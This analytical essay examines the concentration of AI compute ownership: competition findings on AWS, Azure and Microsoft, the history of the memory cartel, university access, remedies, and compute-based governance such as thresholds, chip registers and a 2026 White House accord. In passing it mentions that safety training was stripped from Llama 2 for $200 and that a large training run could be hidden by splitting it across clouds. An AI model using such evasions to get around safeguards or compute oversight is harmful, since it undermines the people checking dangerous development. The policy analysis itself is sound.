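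Large developers can choose between cloud providers partly because they sign contracts for tens of thousands of chips. A small firm may have put all its data and software on one company's cloud, which is expensive to leave. Competition authorities have found their clearest evidence of market power in such cases.

### What competition authorities have found

After a long investigation of cloud services, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found in July 2025 that Amazon Web Services and Microsoft's Azure both had "substantial and entrenched" market power, according to Mondaq's *CMA Decision To Shelve Cloud Services SMS Investigations Raises Questions* (2026). Customers very rarely switch providers, and few small and medium-sized customers use more than one. Cloud companies charged customers to move their data out, and their services differ so much that software made for one does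 not easily run on another.

Microsoft has an additional advantage. *UK Regulator Probes Microsoft While Backing Voluntary Cloud Rules* (Kirkwood, 2026) reports that the CMA found Microsoft charges more for its business software when customers run it on Amazon's or Google's cloud than on Azure. A customer that already uses Microsoft's software may therefore choose Azure even if Amazon's computers are cheaper.

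The investigators recommended that the CMA consider giving Amazon and Microsoft "strategic market status" in cloud services, which would let it impose rules on how they treat customers. On 31 March 2026 the CMA's board declined to start that process and relied instead on voluntary commitments from both companies. The CMA opened an investigation of Microsoft's business software, and on 16 October it proposed giving Microsoft the status for that software. The status requires lasting market power but is not a finding that a company has broken the law (The Legal 500, *The CMA Turns To Enterprise Software*, 2026). The CMA has until 13 February 2027 to decide (CMA, *Proposed decision*, 2026).

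The CMA reported that by October the voluntary approach had led both companies to abolish data-transfer fees for customers who leave and to begin connecting their data centres with Google's. It said other barriers remained, such as the difficulty of managing users' identities and permissions across several clouds, and it may still open a full investigation. The Indian Express' *UK competition regulator targets Microsoft’s business software grip* quotes both companies welcoming the update. Microsoft read it as an acknowledgement that its position in cloud services did not justify the status.

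The European Union has gone further. Its Digital Markets Act imposes duties on "gatekeepers", normally companies above certain thresholds of revenue and users. In June 2026 the European Commission reached the preliminary view that AWS and Azure are gatekeepers although they miss those thresholds, because they are the two largest cloud providers in the EU (The News International's *EU names AWS, Azure gatekeepers under Digital Markets Act* (2026)). According to TechRadar's *Amazon and Microsoft might soon be forced to significantly change the way*, AWS has 30 per cent of the European market and Azure has 25 per cent, compared with 28 and 21 per cent worldwide. Late in the year, press reports still expected a final decision within weeks. Designation would give the companies six months to make their services work with others', stop locking customers in and stop favouring their own products (The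 Business Times' *Microsoft, Amazon cloud arms set to face deeper scrutiny under EU's* (2026)).

In January 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began studying Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. FTC staff reported in January 2025 that the three cloud companies had gained shares of the AI developers' revenue, rights to be consulted, and in some cases a degree of control. The developers had to spend much of the money they received on their investors' cloud services. The staff warned that the partnerships could make it harder for the developers to change cloud providers and for others to get chips and engineers. They did not conclude that anyone had broken the law.

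These inquiries establish that many customers are locked in to large companies. None found that the hyperscalers had used their stock of AI chips to raise prices. The British figures cover all cloud services, including ordinary storage and databases, so they are not evidence about AI chips in particular.

The memory makers have a worse record than the cloud companies. Between 1999 and 2002, several of them secretly agreed on prices. Samsung pleaded guilty in the United States and paid a $300 million fine, Hynix paid $185 million, and the European Commission fined the cartel €331 million in 2010. American buyers sued again after prices rose in 2016 and 2017, accusing Samsung, Hynix and Micron of colluding to limit supply. A court dismissed the case, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2022, because each company could have had its own reasons to cut supply.

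The same difficulty would arise with 2026 prices. Three companies make 90 per cent of the world's DRAM, so they can watch one another closely, and each knows that extra output would lower the price for all of them. They might therefore limit production without discussing it, which is generally legal. But demand from data centres explains most of the price rise without any such restraint. Idle production lines, or factories the companies postponed while customers were offering to pay for them, would be better evidence of market power than the price.

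### Universities, start-ups and benefits to others

A market can run smoothly and still give too little computing power to research. Suppose an hour on a cluster would be worth $100 to the public if a university used it to test the safety of a medical AI, but the university can pay only $30. An advertising company will pay $60, so it gets the hour, although the research would have been worth more. Economists call the benefit to others a spillover, which, unlike a transfer, is a recognised cause of market failure.

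Start-ups and small firms can also produce spillovers, for example when others copy their ideas. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) notes that forecasts of higher productivity from AI assume broad access to powerful and affordable tools. By contrast, a household that can't afford a graphics card for games bears most of the loss itself, so the case for helping it rests on fairness.

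Several studies suggest that universities have fallen behind in AI research. Ahmed and Wahed (2020) examined 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences and found that after 2012, when deep learning took off, large companies and elite universities published more in AI than expected from earlier trends, while less prestigious universities published less. Ahmed and Wahed attributed this to unequal access to computing power, but companies were also hiring researchers and had more data, and conference papers aren't enough to fully separate these causes. Korinek and Vipra cite a report that 73 per cent of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2022, up from 21 per cent in 2004. Many presumably went for the pay, although companies can also recruit by offering access to chips.

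Khandelwal and colleagues (2024) surveyed 50 researchers at 35 academic institutions. Two thirds rated their satisfaction with their computing power at three or less out of five, and only 10 per cent had access to H100s, then the standard chip in industry. The sample is small, and people who are short of chips may be more likely to respond. The survey also doesn't measure what the public loses when researchers have limited computing power. A researcher with eight older GPUs can still study small models or find ways to make training cheaper.

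Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, argues that academics without large amounts of computing power may be unable to reproduce or challenge companies' claims about their most powerful models. If only the developers can run the necessary tests, the public has to rely on their results.

Most of the evidence on start-ups comes from the rental market. In the shortage of early 2026, even a small firm with enough money could fail to find chips. But a start-up with a promising product can raise capital, as xAI did on a large scale. The case for public help is therefore stronger for universities, which can't sell shares in research that benefits everyone.

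### Making it easier to switch clouds

Rules on switching aim to reduce lock-in. From January 2027 the EU's Data Act bars cloud companies from charging customers for leaving. A firm that would save $5,000 a month by moving to another cloud, but would have to pay $50,000 in transfer fees and $100,000 to rewrite its software, would need 30 months to recover the cost. Without the fees it would need 20 months, which is still long enough to deter many firms. OVHcloud, a French cloud company, told the CMA that technical differences were the most important obstacle to switching. The European and British requirements to make services work together address those differences.

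Common standards can hold back new features, because a company can't always make its service compatible with everyone else's and also offer something new. Compliance costs burden small cloud companies more than large ones if the rules apply to both. Transfer fees may also have paid for part of the network, in which case customers who never leave will pay a little more. These drawbacks seem modest next to the benefits for small customers. However, switching rules don't add chips, so they help little while every provider is sold out.

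### Blocking mergers

Merger control prevents companies from gaining market power by buying their competitors, but it does not cover growth through investment, which is how the hyperscalers gained most of their share. Companies can also avoid a formal purchase, as Microsoft did in March 2024 when it hired most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI and paid $650 million to license its technology. In March 2025 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI did not count as a merger under British law.

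The usual thresholds might not catch a purchase of a neocloud either. If Microsoft, with 17.5 per cent of the world's AI compute, bought CoreWeave, with 4.3, the HHI for ownership would rise by

2 × 17.5 × 4.3 ≈ 150

That increase is more than the 100 points in the American guidelines, but the index would reach only about 1,390 to 1,515, below their threshold of 1,800. An authority would have to show that the two compete in a narrower market, such as renting large clusters to AI developers.

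Blocking such purchases could make it harder for neoclouds to grow. Lenders to a neocloud rely on being able to sell its chips if it fails, and hyperscalers would be among the most likely buyers. If the authorities kept them out, the chips would be worth less as collateral and lenders would charge neoclouds more. An authority could reduce this effect by letting hyperscalers buy a failed neocloud's chips when no other buyer came forward, but it would then have to accept more concentration after a crash.

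### Buying computing power for the public

Public money is the most direct answer to the spillover problem, but existing projects are small. Isambard-AI, a British supercomputer that fully opened in 2025, cost £225 million and has 5,448 Nvidia chips roughly as powerful as H100s. Google owned about 900 times as much AI compute at the end of that year. At the same price per chip, a public system with 1 per cent of Google's capacity would cost about £2 billion.

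The European Commission has proposed larger sites, called AI gigafactories, with about 100,000 advanced chips each. At $26,000 per chip, the price Epoch AI assumes for an H100 in 2025, the chips for one site would cost $2.6 billion, before buildings and electricity. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together plan to spend that much in a little over a day in 2026. Even so, 100,000 chips would be a large improvement for European universities. Universities need enough chips to check companies' claims and study questions that companies ignore, which doesn't require as many as Google has.

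Governments can also pay for time on commercial clouds instead of building their own facilities. This lets researchers use the newest chips, but the money goes to the same large owners. Marciniak warns that cloud credits from companies can steer research towards topics that suit the companies' platforms and leave universities dependent on the firms they are supposed to examine. A government that buys its own machines avoids some of that dependence but must replace them every few years.

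During a shortage, either approach to spillovers can also make hardware more expensive for households and small firms. If factories can't make more chips and memory, whatever the government buys for universities is unavailable to others, and the extra demand raises prices. The research may well be worth the higher prices.

### Putting some buyers first

A government could instead tell sellers whom to serve first. The GAIN AI Act, which the US Senate added to its version of the annual defence bill in October 2025, would have required chip companies to give American customers priority over buyers in China and other countries under American arms embargoes. Nvidia opposed it, while Amazon and Microsoft reportedly supported it. Congress left it out of the final bill in December.

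Such a rule favours domestic buyers over foreign ones, and the largest domestic buyers are the hyperscalers. It would not help a small American firm get ahead of Microsoft. It would also have freed few chips at the time, because sales of the H20, Nvidia's chip for China, had almost stopped by then. American chip companies would also lose sales, and Huawei would gain business.

A rule for small buyers, such as one requiring memory makers to reserve a share of output for consumers at the old price, would be closer to what people who complain about shortages want. In the two-buyer example, reserving 70 units for consumers at a price of 10 would undo their loss, but buyers as a whole would get 900 less value from the memory. Data centres, left with 30 units, would pay up to 70 for another one. Anyone who bought a unit at 10 could resell it to them for a profit of nearly 60, much as resellers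 profited from graphics cards in 2020 and 2021. The government would then have to police resale, or much of the reserved memory would end up in data centres anyway.

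## Whether concentrated ownership is a governance problem

Governance here means how a society decides what powerful organisations may do and makes them comply. Five companies own about 71 per cent of the world's AI compute. Critics object that this lets a handful of executives decide how the most powerful AI develops and who may use it, while everyone else has to live with their choices. Others hope it will help oversight, because a government can inspect and instruct five companies far more easily than thousands. Both can be right, since an owner's power to cut off customers could help a regulator stop a dangerous one but could also be used against a customer who has done nothing wrong.

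### Dependence on private owners

Marciniak calls the owners' power "private governance". A company exercises it when its contracts and technical decisions set conditions that matter to society and that the people affected can't easily negotiate. For example, a cloud company's terms of service may forbid certain research or let the company suspend an account. Legally these are ordinary business decisions, but they work much like public rules for a hospital that stores its records on that cloud.

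Marciniak thinks the risk to people's rights is greatest when four conditions hold together: people need the service to take part in economic or social life, the provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque, and nobody can get them reviewed. He doesn't object to size in itself. A chatbot is easy to replace, because a user can switch to another in minutes. Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services are hard for many firms to replace, since Britain's competition authority found that customers very rarely switch. Competing AI models may also run on the same cloud or the same make of chip, which leaves users with less choice than they appear to have. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of American congressional hearings, quotes a 2023 claim by Kak and colleagues that almost every AI start-up and research laboratory depends on the big technology companies.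 xAI, which has since built its own data centres, is one of the few exceptions.

Europeans have little direct legal protection against this kind of power. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights binds EU institutions, and member states when they apply EU law, so a start-up that loses its cloud account usually can't invoke it against the cloud provider. The start-up has to rely on narrower laws about data, competition or AI. The AI Act requires some organisations to assess how a high-risk system will affect people's rights before they use it, but that duty doesn't cover every cloud contract or data-centre investment.

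Marciniak reviews other people's studies and legal cases and measures nothing himself, so his article shows how concentration could harm rights but not how often it does. Hyperscalers are large enough to influence a region's plans for its electricity grid, and in parts of London where data centres compete for connections, a lack of grid capacity has delayed new housing. But some of his cases show that governments can still set terms for owners who need local land, power or water. Ireland's regulator has set new conditions for connecting data centres, Ohio has approved a special tariff for them, and a Chilean court ordered a climate assessment of a planned data centre near Santiago.

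### Entrenched companies and states

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) classes the concentration of power as a systemic risk, one that can arise from the way AI fits into society even if no AI system malfunctions. For example, AI could replace the many people whose cooperation rulers and companies have always needed. Soldiers, officials and engineers can refuse orders, strike or talk to journalists. If AI systems did most of their work, whoever controlled the compute that ran those systems would need far fewer people's consent. At the extreme, a regime could become impossible to remove, which Grey and Segerie count as an existential risk.

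This worry applies to governments as much as to companies. A government that wanted control of most of the world's AI compute would need to coerce or take over only five firms, all of them American. However, the argument assumes that AI can replace most of those workers and that its owners can keep it from everyone else. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sensibly requires anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment to explain how influence becomes harmful and why the means of correcting it fail. Ownership figures alone don't meet that standard, because Google can own a quarter of the world's AI compute while courts, elections and competitors still constrain it.

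### Countries that depend on foreign data centres

Most countries have no large owner of AI compute, and nearly three quarters of the AI compute sold since 2022 is in the United States. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) uses "Compute South" for countries that host some AI chips, but mostly ones suited to running models rather than developing them, and "Compute Desert" for countries that host none. Countries in the Compute South have less influence over how AI develops, and those in the Compute Desert have hardly any.

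Two recent cases show how part of a public institution's work can depend on a company in another country. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost access to his Microsoft email after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had not suspended services to the court. Four months later Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to an Israeli military unit, after the *Guardian* reported that the unit kept recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. People who welcomed one of these events may well have deplored the other.

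A foreign owner's home government can also decide how much compute other countries get. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited how many advanced AI chips most countries could buy, including allies such as Poland and Switzerland. The Trump administration withdrew it in May, before companies had to comply.

Marciniak defines digital sovereignty as the practical ability of public institutions to protect data, audit systems, keep essential services running in a crisis and change suppliers. He does not think each country should make everything itself. A state may have full legal authority over the AI in its hospitals and still lack the experts to check it. American cloud companies also depend on other countries for Taiwanese factories, Korean memory and Dutch machines. This gives those few countries some leverage, but it doesn't help countries that supply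 none of these things.

### Compute as a point of regulation

The argument for oversight comes mainly from Sastry and colleagues, who give four reasons why governments can regulate compute more easily than data, algorithms or finished models.

Compute is detectable because a cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, and large data centres cover several football fields and need permits and grid connections. A government could still miss one underground or inside a factory, and finding the building doesn't show which models run there. Compute is also excludable, since a chip's holder can keep others from using it. It is quantifiable too, because the number of chips, multiplied by their speed and the time they run, gives a ceiling on the size of model that someone could have trained. A research team's talent can't be measured that way. Finally, the supply chain for compute is concentrated.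 AI chips for data centres made up less than 1 per cent of advanced chips in 2022, and fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips, so a regulator can supervise them without regulating phones and laptops.

Only the supply chain involves concentration, and that concentration is among chip makers rather than owners. This weakens the link between oversight and concentrated ownership. Sastry and colleagues discuss an international register of AI chips, which could record each chip when it leaves the factory and each time it changes hands. The register would work with thousands of owners as long as nearly all AI chips came from TSMC, though checking it would take many more inspectors.

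Governments could use these properties to see who is developing advanced AI, to influence who gets the means to do so, and to enforce rules. Under one drastic proposal, a public "compute reserve" would buy most new AI chips at market prices and release them gradually, to slow AI progress when safety work falls behind. Under another, each chip would carry a digital licence that a regulator must renew, and a chip without a valid licence would slow down or stop. Sastry and colleagues disagree among themselves about which of these ideas are desirable. They warn that hackers, or a government abusing its power, could use the licences to switch off other people's computers.

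### The rules so far

Actual rules have been more modest. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report to the government any training run above 10²⁶ operations, or above 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological data. Sastry and colleagues estimated that 10²⁶ operations would cost at least $100 million to rent, so the general rule spared universities and small firms. Owners also had to report data centres above 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s. The Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud companies to check the identity of foreign customers training very large models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before those checks took effect.

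The EU's AI Act, whose rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A California law in force since January 2026 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

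These laws use compute to decide which developers to regulate. They don't require data centre owners to monitor their customers or withhold chips from anyone. American export controls do withhold chips, but they apply to sales abroad, and to a few chip designers and equipment makers rather than to the hyperscalers.

### An agreement among six companies

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred term for AI. Under the accord, each company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, have an internal team check that monitoring, have an outside auditor assess it, and have an independent board committee oversee the whole process, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.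 By 3 December the government and the companies had agreed that the companies would hire the auditors by the end of the year and aim to have the board committees meet by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

It is hard to imagine thousands of companies agreeing on this much in ten weeks, but concentrated ownership doesn't quite explain how the signers managed it. The accord covers the largest users of compute far better than the largest owners. Its signers include all five of the frontier developers whose compute use Epoch AI estimated. Among the largest owners, Google and Meta signed, and they own about 36 per cent of the world's AI compute. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, which own about 35 per cent, did not. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that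 Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign.

The agreement is also weak because it is not legally enforceable, and Trump told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement creates no common government-appointed auditor and sets no single testing method. A company that hires a strict auditor may therefore look worse than one that hires a lenient one, and outsiders can't compare their findings. The promises may still gain some force, since Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), a law firm's commentary, points out that voluntary commitments can come to define reasonable conduct even for companies that didn't sign. In a lawsuit over an accident, for example, a judge might ask why an AI developer had no outside auditor when its competitors did.

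### Five owners or five thousand

The world had roughly 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. That total could be split among five owners with 4 million each, or among five thousand owners with 4,000 each. Actual ownership is much closer to the first case.

Sastry and colleagues assume that an H100 performs 990 trillion training operations per second at its peak and achieves about 30 per cent of that in practice. A training run of 10²⁶ operations then takes

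10²⁶ ÷ (number of chips × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.3) seconds

One of the five owners could finish in about a day if all its chips worked together perfectly, while one of the five thousand would need 2.7 years. A regulator looking for the largest training runs would have to check only five owners in the first case and, unless owners pooled their chips, would find few such runs in the second. Spreading ownership might therefore slow the development of the most powerful AI, which some people would consider an advantage. But each small owner could pass the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in a little over three months, so the European Commission could have thousands of developers to supervise. Each owner's chips would draw about 5 megawatts and fit inside an ordinary industrial building.

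Refusing dangerous customers is easier with few owners, and so is refusing harmless ones. Suppose each owner correctly turns away a customer planning a cyberattack 99 times out of 100. Suppose also that a harmless but unpopular customer, such as a critic of the industry, has a 90 per cent chance of refusal from each owner. If every owner decides independently, the results are:

| Number of owners | Chance that the attacker finds a supplier | Chance that the unpopular customer finds none |
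|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 59% |
| 50 | 39% | 0.5% |
| 5,000 | almost 100% | almost 0% |

The refusal rates are invented, and five American companies facing the same government and the same newspapers would not decide independently. Still, no number of owners gives good results in both columns. A law that requires every owner to refuse certain uses, and the dominant owners to serve everybody else on equal terms, can do better than either number.

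Some other harms are also worse with five owners, and others with five thousand. Any of the five would have more than twice the compute that OpenAI used at the end of 2025, enough to alarm a government, while one of the five thousand could do little alone. A state would find it much harder to seize control of thousands of firms than of five. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) lists market concentration together with single points of failure. An attack that disabled one of the five would remove a fifth of the world's AI compute, while an attack on a small owner would remove a five-thousandth, unless the small owners all used the same faulty software. Small owners would probably spend less on security, though, so a model would be easier to steal from one of them, and a thief can run a copy on a modest number of chips.

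### Regulators under the owners' influence

Oversight of a few companies fails if they end up controlling their regulators, a problem economists call regulatory capture. A few large firms can easily coordinate their lobbying, and each has a lot to gain from it, whereas most of the public has little reason to organise. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, argues that the companies with the most influence over AI have strong reasons to resist environmental rules. Capture can also mean strict rules that incumbents can afford to follow but newcomers cannot. Officials who lack technical staff will depend on the companies to explain the technology.

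The United States will soon test this. In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force" that he said would consult consumers, public-interest groups and religious organisations as well as AI companies (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). The government's account of its December meeting on the accord mentions only officials and the companies that signed it.

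The risk of capture is a reason to design oversight carefully, because leaving five owners unsupervised would not reduce their influence. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) proposes independent bodies that can demand documents and testimony. Sastry and colleagues want judicial review, protection for whistleblowers and public reports, and they would exempt small-scale computing altogether. If large companies do write the rules, the exemption would protect start-ups that stay below the threshold.

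### Rented chips

The owner of a chip often doesn't decide what it computes, so a regulator who dealt only with owners would be asking Amazon about models that Anthropic builds. If the five thousand owners in the example rented all their chips to a single developer, control over AI would be more concentrated than it is now.

Renting can help a regulator, however, because the cloud company becomes a second source of information. It knows who is paying for how many chips and for how long, which is enough to notice a very large training run without reading the customer's data. Sastry and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could make access to large clusters conditional on an audit of the customer's model. They would have governments set the conditions, since a cloud company earns money from every customer it approves. A developer might hide a large run by splitting it. If a run of 10²⁶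 operations were divided equally among five cloud companies, each would see only 2 × 10²⁵, so they would have to compare records to detect it. For now such splitting is inefficient, because chips in distant data centres exchange data slowly.

Renting computing power also lets each party blame another. If an employer's AI system wrongly rejects a job applicant, the employer may blame the developer, which may blame the cloud company. Marciniak recommends that the organisation using the system stay responsible for the whole service.

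### When older capabilities spread

Cheaper computing weakens any oversight that relies on capable models needing large amounts of compute. If developers need about a sixth as much training compute each year to reach the same capability, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two, below even the European threshold. One of the five thousand small owners could then train it in 27 days. A regulator could keep lowering the threshold, but each cut would bring more harmless developers under oversight.

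Some dangerous abilities don't require much compute. AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, and a successor might help someone design a pathogen. Safeguards can also be cheap to remove from released models. Researchers removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 using one GPU and $200.

Sastry and colleagues accept that oversight will stop working for any given capability, but they argue that the largest developers will still reach new capabilities first, so governments that watch them get a warning. Society can use that time, and the large owners' compute, to prepare defences, for example by finding and fixing software flaws before criminals have AI that can find them. But open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only four to ten months, and many hospitals and utilities take longer than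 that to update their computers.

### Whether spreading compute helps

Some economic remedies reduce dependence without greatly increasing the number of owners. Rules that make it easier to switch clouds let customers leave a company that treats them badly, and the regulator still has the same few data-centre companies to supervise. These rules also make it easier for a customer refused for good reason to go to another cloud, so clouds would need a common standard for refusals. Blocking a merger between two hyperscalers, or between a hyperscaler and a neocloud, keeps one more owner in the market, but a regulator that can supervise five companies can also supervise a sixth.

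Public compute for universities should improve oversight, because it would let researchers check companies' claims. *The Digital Gorilla* supports public infrastructure so that states and citizens have their own AI and don't depend entirely on companies. The California law that regulates large developers also includes plans for a public cluster, CalCompute. Sastry and colleagues add that recipients of subsidised compute need supervision too, since some scientists have used public money for unjustifiably risky research. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that shared facilities are rare because owners can meter compute and deny it to others, which makes a compute commons necessary for those left out but also hard to build.

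A remedy for concentrated ownership would harm governance if it gave thousands of owners clusters able to train dangerous models, with no register of chips and no duties on those owners. No government is proposing this, and a government with a budget of a few billion pounds could not afford it. At present, therefore, the usual economic remedies mostly help governance, or at least do it little harm.

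Sastry and colleagues note that international agreement on the responsible use of compute could become more difficult as more states acquire it, but that denying it to states with weak institutions would mostly hurt poorer ones. They suggest reserving part of existing data centres for the Global South at subsidised prices while countries there build their own capacity over many years. That would give researchers in Nairobi or Dhaka access quickly, but a foreign company could still cut it off.
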